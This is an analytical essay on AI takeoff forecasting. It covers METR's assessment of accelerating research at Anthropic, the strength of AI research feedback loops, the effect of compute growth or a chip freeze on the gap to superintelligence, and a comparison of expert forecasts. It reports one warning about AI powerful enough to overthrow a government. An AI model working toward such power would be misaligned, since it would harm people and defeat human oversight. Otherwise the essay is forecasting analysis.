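Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is much more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at between 0.1 and 0.2. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, which show that its models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time were those that take a person about 15 minutes, and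 July was no better than the average. Naam compares those 15 minutes with the roughly four hours that benchmarks would suggest for one of OpenAI's recent models.

METR's assessment came after both estimates and provides a rough check on them. If the loop has a strength of 0.5, each unit of progress from outside sources, such as new chips and new staff, leads AI to add half a unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 units. In general, a loop of strength s makes progress 1 / (1 − s) times as fast as it would be otherwise.

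| Basis | Strength of the loop | Pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR's 1.9, with AI labour causing 44% of the acceleration | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| METR's 1.9, with AI causing 80% | 0.42 | 1.7 times |
| METR's 1.9, with AI causing all of it | 0.47 | 1.9 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1 | Rises without limit |

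By this check, the November findings are consistent with a loop that is not yet self-sustaining. A loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself would about double the pace while staff and chips keep growing. The findings do count against Naam's estimate, because a loop that weak would hardly affect the index. His estimate fits only if the true acceleration was near METR's lower value of 1.3 and AI directly caused less than about 80% of it.

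The check assumes that the loop stayed equally strong long enough for its effects to settle, but AI's help to researchers has been growing quickly. The Indian Express reports that employees who describe a 12-fold gain from the latest internal model had reported about half as much from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really doubled between those models, and the newer one scored less than five points higher, the gain per point would already exceed 15%. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, and researchers' labour is only part of research effort. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling labour makes research 46% faster, so the newer model would have to score less than three points higher for the gain per point to exceed 15%.

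OpenAI's data are more consistent with METR's findings than they seem. They record how often AI finishes a task without help, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly work alongside it. A system that needs correcting on one task in five can still save its user a lot of time. OpenAI's figures also stop in July, before Anthropic had finished training two of the three new models in METR's analysis. Still, OpenAI's figures suggest that AI is a long way from doing all AI research. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise wrote on 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.

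OpenAI has not published a figure comparable to METR's 1.9, but in November it released a record of its base models' perplexity over time and proposed that other companies do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A faster fall would be a sign of acceleration that doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks. But base-model perplexity would miss gains from post-training, and a company would also have to publish how much compute each model used before anyone could separate better software from more chips.

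Outside Anthropic, METR also finds fast progress in public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A feedback loop can also be strong for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, where AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, making that one 10 times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, and no further improvement to it could cut the total below 50%. AI probably helps most where researchers can check results easily, as in making code run faster, but some of those gains are limited. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

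AI could become much better at improving algorithms, and so keep the loop going, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. Anthropic's index would rise whether or not that other work kept pace, because it mostly contains checkable tasks. Superintelligence requires broad ability, so a rise in the index alone can't show how fast superintelligence is approaching.

### What a growing company shows about fixed chips

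Anthropic's stock of chips kept growing throughout the period METR studied. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute still grew at its old rate. That growth contributed to every new model and let researchers test methods at scales they had not reached before. Many of the largest past gains came from methods that work best at large scale.

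A rough calculation suggests that if Anthropic had stopped adding chips in October 2025, help from AI would have kept it at roughly its old pace or left it somewhat slower. The calculation assumes that the company's research compute would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold in a year, like the world's, that software progress was 2.8 times as fast as before, and that AI labour and research compute explain all of that speedup. Greenblatt's formula then gives about 1.1 years of progress in that year if AI labour had done everything, and about 0.7 years if extra compute had grown in step with AI labour.

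The calculation shows that the pace at a growing company can double even if there would be almost no acceleration on fixed chips. It isn't evidence that a software-only explosion is impossible, because the explosion that Eth and Davidson describe starts when AI does all the research. In Forethought's simulation, the AI supplies hundreds of times the labour of the staff it replaces, while Anthropic's researchers have had perhaps 2 to 10 times their former labour.

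The same caution applies to METR's finding on bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident. According to Barlark, Tadepalli agrees about experiment compute, but because Anthropic can acquire more of it. Experiment compute may not look like a bottleneck as long as a company can keep buying more, even if the company would do badly without it.

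A single company can also expand in ways the industry as a whole can't, by renting chips from slower competitors or buying them with revenue from better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat revenue as a separate feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and data. That loop may already contribute to Anthropic's progress, and it would disappear if the number of chips were fixed.

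Anthropic's record can show how much AI helps at roughly today's balance of labour and compute. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when labour grows hundreds of times and compute doesn't, which depends on how easily labour can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution). In the formula for the shortage, with compute fixed and both inputs given equal weight, 10 times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast if the elasticity is 1 and 2.4 times as fast if it is 0.71. METR's interval implies software progress between 2 and 4.6 times as fast, which is consistent with either elasticity. With 1,000 times the labour, research would be more than six times as fast at the higher elasticity as at the lower one.

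## How compute growth moves the dates in forecasting models

Anthropic's record can't show how having fewer new chips would have changed its pace, so forecasters need models to estimate that. In most of these models, compute growth first helps AI reach the level at which it takes over AI research, and then helps it get from there to superintelligence. The second effect can be much smaller, because software may improve many times faster after automation while chip factories continue at their old pace.

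### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose superintelligence requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automated AI research, a millionfold gain that Forethought also uses as an illustration, and that compute and software each grow fourfold a year. A fourfold gain is 0.6 orders of magnitude, so together they add 1.2 a year, and getting from automated AI research to superintelligence takes 6 / 1.2 = 5 years.

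If automation makes software progress 10 times as fast, software adds 6 orders of magnitude a year and compute adds 0.6, so the gap shrinks to about 11 months. If a shortage of compute limits the speed-up to 2 times, the gap is 3.3 years.

| Software progress after automation | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster than before | 5.0 years | 7.7 years | 10.0 years |
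| 2 times as fast | 3.3 years | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 times as fast | 10.9 months | 11.6 months | 12.0 months |

Slower compute growth lengthens the gap by a year in the middle row but by only about three weeks in the bottom row. So for someone who expects a tenfold speed-up, even a large error in forecasting the compute buildout can have little effect on the estimated gap.

Slower compute growth delays automated AI research more than it delays the later step to superintelligence, because the speed-up from automation has not yet happened. If automated AI research is four orders of magnitude away today, reaching it takes 3.3 years when compute grows fourfold a year and 5.1 years when it grows 1.5-fold. With a tenfold speed-up afterwards, the slower compute growth would delay superintelligence by almost two years, nearly all of it before automation. With a twofold speed-up, the delay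 would be 2.8 years, about a third of it after automation.

The example keeps the speed-up constant for the whole gap, although ideas get harder to find. It also assumes that software improves at the same pace however many chips there are, which the sceptics dispute. The forecasting models differ mainly in how they handle these two simplifications.

### Davidson's model of 2023

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) also divides a distance by a speed, but mainly to study the approach to AGI. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible, but the evidence was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large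 as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more steps of that size might be enough, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two.

He calculated the speed by multiplying the efficiency of software, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. That spending depends on how much the world spends on compute and the share that goes to a single run. The table shows the growth he assumed once companies and governments had recognised AI's economic potential, excluding any help from AI.

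| Input | Assumed growth |
|---|---|
| World spending on compute | Doubles every 3 years |
| Share of the world's chips used for the largest run | Rises quickly, then reaches a limit |
| Operations per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster |
| Software efficiency | Doubles about every 2.2 years |

Effective compute would then grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share was rising and 0.4 a year afterwards, so four orders of magnitude would take about eight years.

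Davidson's full simulation adds AI that does a growing share of the work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. It also limits how much extra labour can speed up software research, because that research needs compute for experiments. With his best guesses, the time from 20% to 100% of tasks fell to about five years. When he varied the inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

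Davidson's median year for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which used the same estimates of the compute needed for training. One reason was larger spending on training runs. Davidson also counted AI's help with research and the possibility that companies would use large amounts of inference compute to get more out of systems below human level.

He expected the gap between AGI and superintelligence to last less than a year, though he gave it less attention. He reasoned that AGI would multiply research effort more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. A tenfold speed-up would then produce ten doublings in a year, or about a thousandfold gain. The main simulation starts from a more conservative doubling time of 2.5 years, at which the same speed-up would produce four doublings in a year, or a 16-fold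 gain. Neither calculation accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

Hardware has since grown faster than he expected. His assumptions about spending and operations per dollar imply that the world's compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year at first, but the world's AI compute has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. Software has also improved faster. With newer data, his model gives a median for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Faster growth in the inputs has made the model's date about a decade earlier, with no change to the basic framework.

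### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its newer model, from December 2025, follows a leading AI company through three stages.

| Stage | Ends when | How compute matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automating coding | AI can replace all of the company's coders | Slower compute growth delays this point |
| 2. Automating research taste | AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher, and so can do all AI research | A limited supply of experiments reduces the benefit of automated coding |
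| 3. Intelligence explosion | AI reaches superintelligence, and eventually the limits of intelligence | Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but some runs still need more compute |

The group defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which they outperform the median professional. To estimate how much effective compute the first stage needs, the group extrapolates METR's time horizon and guesses how long a horizon AI would need to replace coders. It then simulates how quickly a company would reach that level of compute, allowing for help from AI and for slower growth in compute and staff.

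Davidson and Houlden base their forecast of an intelligence explosion mostly on gains in software efficiency. The AI Futures Project looks instead at how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. When the number of experiments is limited, faster coding soon stops helping, but choosing them well still makes each one more valuable.

The model therefore includes a test for what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take less time than the last if taste improved but compute and coding ability stayed the same. This happens in 38% of the simulations that use the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters. With his median estimates, each doubling would instead take 20% longer than the one before.

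Some simulations go from automated research to superintelligence within months. In others, rapid progress stalls until more chips are available, and compute growth matters most in these slower cases. The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, assumed no growth in compute after automation. Including that growth made very slow transitions less likely, since a company whose software progress is slowing still gets new chips. Very fast transitions also became less likely, but mainly because the group now expects AI's research taste to improve more slowly.

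Comparing the two models also shows how much compute affects the first date. With median estimates, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes the delay to four changes:

- slower projected growth in compute and staff, about one year;
- including experiment compute as an input to research, about one year;
- less help from AI before coding is automated, about two years;
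- other revised estimates, about one year.

The third change partly corrects the first simplification in the worked example. In the old model, if AI made research twice as productive, software improved twice as fast forever.

The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives less than a year after automated coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives less than three years after. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He thinks these could still bring superintelligence within three years if improved research taste alone could not. The time from automated coding to superintelligence includes the second stage, so it is longer than the time from automated AI research to superintelligence.

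In January 2026 the group corrected an error, which moved its forecast for the superhuman coder slightly later and slightly lengthened the transition that follows. A month later, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) raised a larger problem with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. One of the 33, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can by itself move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

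Varying one parameter moves the date across a range of 21 years, far more than the two years that the new compute assumptions added. But the AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that its projected growth in compute and staff slows over time, which stretches out the late end of its forecast. A pessimistic guess about the time horizon therefore delays the date by more years than it would if compute kept growing at today's rate.

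### A slowdown in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how much a slowdown would delay AI if compute were the main limit on research. Their model has two equations. In the first,

Y = F(A × C)

Y is METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second describes how fast algorithms improve:

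dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model has no term for human or AI labour, which Whitfill and colleagues state rules out a software-only explosion.

If experiment compute, E, grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. This ratio corresponds to r, the returns to software research. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the equations can reproduce this only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute starts to double half as often, the time horizon does too.

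Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but hardly at all in algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon rose roughly as the theory requires, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

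The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay the same horizon by seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because companies reach the easier ones before 2028, while compute is still growing quickly. If the levelling off in the small test is real, the delays grow, and a one-week time horizon would come seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

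A 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, applies the same logic to AGI. Companies can't expand at today's rate for long after 2030 because the next steps would cost trillions of dollars, so they will either reach AGI during the present expansion or face many years of slower gains in efficiency. On this view, a small difference in how much compute AGI needs could move its date by a decade.

But the post also gives a reason to doubt that progress depends so strictly on compute. Since 2024, time horizons have doubled about every three and a half months instead of every seven, although compute costs have risen no faster than before. The post attributes this to a one-off increase in reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress there was speeding up as late as October 2026.

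That assessment also allows a rough test of the model by Whitfill and colleagues. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the 1.9-fold acceleration, so in a model without labour, only experiment compute could explain it. With a λ/β of 0.95, which Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, and a normal growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, Anthropic's experiment compute would have had to grow about 30-fold in a year. Even at the low end of METR's interval, it would have had to grow 11-fold. Growth that fast is hard to believe, so labour, including AI labour, probably matters more than it does in the model. The forecast of long delays is best read as a description of what would happen if AI's help to researchers did not grow before the slowdown began.

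### When chips are waiting for software

In the models discussed so far, more compute always brings AGI closer. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what happens if a lack of ideas delays AGI while the number of chips keeps growing. They were responding to writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected cheap hardware to lead to human-level AI within a few decades.

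Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that an early intelligence explosion should be gradual and a late one sudden, because hardware would limit the first and software the second. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level system will use about as much computing power as its builders can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, and progress after that can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have passed the necessary level years earlier, so the builders could run many copies, or much faster ones, as soon as they found the right algorithm.

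In the worked example, suppose the chips for automated AI research are in place five years before anyone finds a necessary idea. If compute grew fourfold a year, the company would have about 1,000 times as much as it needed by then. Training a model on all of it would cover three of the six orders of magnitude to superintelligence. That would halve the gap, to about two and a half years with no speed-up or five and a half months with a tenfold speed-up. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the company would have less than eight times as much as it needed, and the gap would shrink by about 15%.

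Sandberg's case for a software limit depends on research being hard to speed up. He argues that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because new ideas are rare and researchers have to wait for the results of experiments. This also casts doubt on a sudden explosion, because a large number of AI researchers may not be able to speed up research either, unless they also think much faster and need fewer experiments. In that case, the overhang would allow larger training runs and an immediate jump in capability, but progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate.

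The usual reply is that competing developers leave few chips idle. A company with 1,000 times the compute it needed five years ago will use it to train larger models, let them reason for longer and sell the results, so it is likely to reach AGI as soon as its software is barely good enough. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes one way this could happen. If nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough compute to run hundreds of millions of leading AI systems. Companies could then automate AI research sooner by having weaker systems try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. He thought this could easily bring AGI forward by five years if training it took as much compute as he expected. In that case, the extra chips would mostly make AGI arrive earlier, rather than shorten the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

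The reply works well against an overhang in training compute if imperfect software can make use of more chips. It fails if nothing works until someone finds a missing idea, as Byrnes expects. It is also weaker against an overhang in inference compute, because owners can switch chips from serving customers to AI research within days. The chips that trained the first AGI can also run many copies of it, unless early systems need as much inference compute as Ord thinks they might.

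**AGI timing and the speed of progress.** In Davidson's model, earlier AGI goes with faster progress, at least in the approach to AGI, which is the opposite of Sandberg's argument. Lowering his median training requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 10^31 operations (with 2020 algorithms) raised his estimated chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% within a year from about 25% to about 40%. If AGI is easier to train, the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks is smaller. The largest training run also still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a company can increase that share quickly. In the AI Futures Model, early AGI also tends to go with fast transitions, because the assumptions that make AI research easy to automate also make it accelerate afterwards.

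Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, isn't sure the model is right about this. Part of him expects a late transition to be extremely fast, because so much compute will have accumulated and the first methods to succeed will probably waste a lot of it. Both patterns could hold, since an early date would suggest that the remaining problems are easy, while each further year of chip production would add to the compute a breakthrough could use. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the delay comes from a missing idea or from a lack of compute.

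### A freeze on new chips

The difference between the three views is clearest if the supply of chips stops. Imagine that no company anywhere can add chips after a certain day, but all of them can keep using those they have and keep improving their software. The freeze could begin before AGI or on the day AI takes over AI research. (AGI here means a system that can do so.)

| View | Freeze before AGI | Freeze once AI does the research |
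|---|---|---|
| Better software is enough | AGI comes years later, followed by a short gap | The gap hardly changes |
| Computing power will run short | AGI may be delayed by decades | A burst of progress, then a near standstill |
| New hardware will arrive in time | AGI comes later, by an amount that depends on how far software relies on chips | AI gets as far as software can take it, then waits for the freeze to end |

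A freeze before AGI would cause a delay on any of the three views, because human researchers can't suddenly speed up to compensate. In the worked example, with four orders of magnitude remaining, automated AI research would arrive in 6.6 years instead of 3.3 if software kept improving fourfold a year. If software improved only 40% as fast on fixed chips, as the evidence on scale suggests it might, it would take nearly 17 years. Growing help from AI would shorten both the 6.6-year and 17-year waits.

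People who think better software is enough would expect the freeze to do little after that. At a tenfold speed-up, the gap would be 12 months instead of 11. The freeze would also have kept chips from piling up during the delay, so the later AGI would not have an unusually large stock to draw on. A pause in AI development that let chip production continue would postpone AGI but leave more hardware available when it arrived, which could shorten the gap. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing hardware progress as one possible protection against a sudden late breakthrough, though he doubted anyone would want it.

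In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where only compute drives research, software would improve about sevenfold in the first five years of a freeze on new chips, compared with about a thousandfold if chips kept arriving. This estimate uses their λ/β of 0.95 and assumes that software initially improves fourfold a year and that doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of new ideas. Each later gain would take longer, so AGI might not come until the freeze ended. If AI labour also contributes to research, as Anthropic's record suggests, the delay would be shorter but could still be very long.

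On the shortage view, a freeze on the day AI takes over research would affect the gap even more. The next table shows the time needed to gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute. It uses the earlier example, in which automation immediately raises the pace of research to a ceiling proportional to the number of chips.

| Ceiling with the initial chips | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year | No new chips |
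|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times the old pace | 2.0 years | 5.0 years | 45 years |
| 5.7 times | 2.8 years | 7.7 years | 250 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 9.4 years | 720 years |

With a ceiling of 2 and fast compute growth, the gap is 3.3 years, the same as in the simple example. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the gap is 9.4 years instead of 4.3, because fewer new chips also mean less research. When chips arrive quickly, the height of the ceiling changes the gap by little more than a year. A sceptic and an optimist could therefore forecast similar gaps and still disagree completely about what a freeze would do.

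The longest figures mean that progress would practically stop before it reached six orders of magnitude, and they should not be read as forecasts. They also depend heavily on how much progress superintelligence requires. If three orders of magnitude were enough, a company with a ceiling of 32 would need about 17 months on frozen chips, and one with a ceiling of 2 would need about 22 years.

A freeze after automation removes the two feedback loops, better chips and more factories, that some people expect to deliver new hardware in time. In Forethought's rapid scenario, with a millionfold gain from software, AI might reach superintelligence before the missing chips made much difference. In its bumpy scenario, with only a thousandfold gain, AI would become clearly superhuman in some fields, and then progress would slow. AI could still design better chips and plan new factories during the freeze,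 so hardware might grow unusually fast once the freeze was lifted, unless the rules also forbade companies to prepare.

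## What current forecasts of superintelligence assume about compute

Forecasters used to derive their dates directly from the growth of compute. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Cotra estimated how much compute it might take to train a human-level system and projected when developers would have that much. This gave a date of about 2050, and a later update gave about 2040, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. In November 2026, Cotra instead started from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and asked what would happen if the acceleration compounded. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This method leaves compute in the background and assumes it keeps growing at its old rate. Many recent forecasts do the same, so their assumptions about hardware are easy to miss.

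### Forecasts that have moved closer

The dates in *AI 2027* have moved both earlier and later. In the original scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027* by Alexander, a contributor to the scenario. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project used a new model and pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years.

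Explanations for this delay differ. 一色's Japanese trade article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the later dates to shortages of power, data centres and chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasters' own account, attributes much of the delay to AI giving less help before coding is fully automated, and only about two years of it to compute.

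The dates then moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast still earlier dates, mainly because of METR's report. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

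In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He explains why in lectures reprinted in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its current pace, according to a Japanese news report from HeadTopics, *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*,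 Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Chan and colleagues had already published a less abrupt forecast in September. They report that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They think full automation within a few years is a serious possibility, but give no date for it.

### Forecasts that remain longer

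In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the November dates partly because extra experiment compute may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. He calculates that if that compute grew to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

He also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as Anthropic's staff report. In Greenblatt's formula, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, an older model. Losing that much compute would slow research to 0.7^0.45, or 85% of its previous pace. A 1.3-fold gain in labour would offset that loss. This estimate leaves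 out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full gain from AI is probably larger, but the survey still makes a sevenfold gain look doubtful.

Alexander's own timeline is much longer than the one in the scenario he helped write. *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects a global compute shortage around 2028, which could slow progress more than he expects if better algorithms depend heavily on compute. He thinks self-improvement could stall for lack of compute or become extremely fast, and that nobody knows which will happen.

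Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch AI, said in a 2025 interview with Patel that they expected AGI to take another three decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, also reports late dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters.

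| Forecast | Stated | AGI or automated AI research | Gap or date for superintelligence | Assumption about hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Mid-2027 | Less than a year | No growth in compute after automation |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2025 | In about 30 years | No date | Software progress depends on compute (implied by their other work) |
| AI Futures model | December 2025 | Automated coding in 2031 | Superintelligence in 2034 | Compute keeps growing, but more slowly over time |
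| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | June 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | No date | Each expert makes their own |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Months-long projects by mid-2028 | Progress 10 times as fast about 1.5 years after full automation | Growth continues before automation (implied), then chips stay fixed without limiting research |
| Naam | September 2026 | No date | No runaway progress soon | Diminishing returns limit progress even if chips keep arriving (implied) |
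| Cotra | November 2026 | No separate date | Superintelligence within a year, by naive extrapolation | Training and experiment compute grow at their old rates |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably 2027 | 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 | Recent growth continues (implied by the simple extrapolations) |
| Patel | November 2026 | Within a couple of years | Superintelligence by 2030 | Available chips can test enough ideas (implied) |
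| Christiano | November 2026 | No separate date | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Chips don't hold back self-improvement (implied) |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | Short | Chips don't prevent a short gap (implied) |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | No date | Superintelligence unlikely in 2027 | Experiment compute matters about as much as AI's help |
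| Alexander | Undated | 50% by 2034 | Unknown | A compute shortage around 2028 may slow progress |

Some of these dates can't be compared because they refer to different events. The survey's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research. Someone could expect that researcher in 2027 and still accept the survey's date of 2050 if they thought AI would struggle to learn other jobs. Alexander's standard is easier than the survey's because it covers only 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

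The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Patel only requires AI to match the best human experts in every field. Tadepalli uses the word for AI that matches or exceeds them, while in the December 2025 model it means AI that surpasses them by a wide margin. Christiano warns about AI powerful enough to overthrow a government, a threshold that depends on governments' defenses as well as AI's abilities.

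### From compute to dates

**Cotra's extrapolation.** Repeated doublings in the pace of progress could lead to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic made about two years of progress in the past year, measured at its old pace. If each further two years' worth of progress doubled the pace again, the next two years' worth would take six months, the following two would take three months, and so on. The total would stay below a year however much progress superintelligence required.

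This only works if research can keep speeding up with the chips available. Suppose instead that a compute shortage limits software progress to 5.7 times its old pace, one of the ceilings in the earlier examples. If software and compute each supplied half of the old progress, and compute still grows at its old rate, overall progress is at most about 3.4 times as fast as before. The table shows how this changes the dates, counting from November 2026.

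| Pace of progress from now on | 3 years of progress at the old pace | 10 years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| Rises immediately to 3.4 times the old pace | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Stays at 1.9 times the old pace | June 2028 | Early 2032 |

If superintelligence is close, the assumption about compute changes the date by months. If superintelligence requires ten years' worth of progress, a ceiling delays it by about two years, even though chips keep arriving. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would delay the dates in the lower two rows. It also leaves out that new chips would raise the ceiling.

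**The AI Futures Project's revision.** METR's estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues use several methods to turn this and other evidence into dates. The simplest extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, without further acceleration, and gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the staff's reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

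The straight-line extrapolation implicitly assumes that compute keeps growing, because growing compute contributed to the recent pace. The earlier calculation for Anthropic suggested that a year with a fixed stock of chips would have brought 0.7 to 1.1 years of progress rather than 1.9. At that pace, the September 2027 date would move to between April 2028 and early 2029.

The earliest date, February 2027, is fragile. It comes from selecting the simulations that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution, and these are unusual. Even Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. If extra experiment compute explains part of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the simulations should be selected to match a smaller contribution from AI, which would favour slower ones.

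In their September paper, Chan and colleagues make opposite assumptions about hardware before and after automation. They predict automation in mid-2028 by extrapolating the growth in METR's time horizon, which they estimate has doubled about every three months since 2024. Developers' compute grew throughout that period, so the extrapolation assumes that it keeps growing. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving compute growth would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. If that happened from September 2026, the predicted date would move to early 2030.

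They assume that after full automation the stock of chips stays fixed and neither compute nor data limits research. They model software progress with the same equation as Whitfill and colleagues, but with research labour in place of experiments. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

Each doubling of software efficiency therefore takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before (2^(β − λ)). If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which point progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

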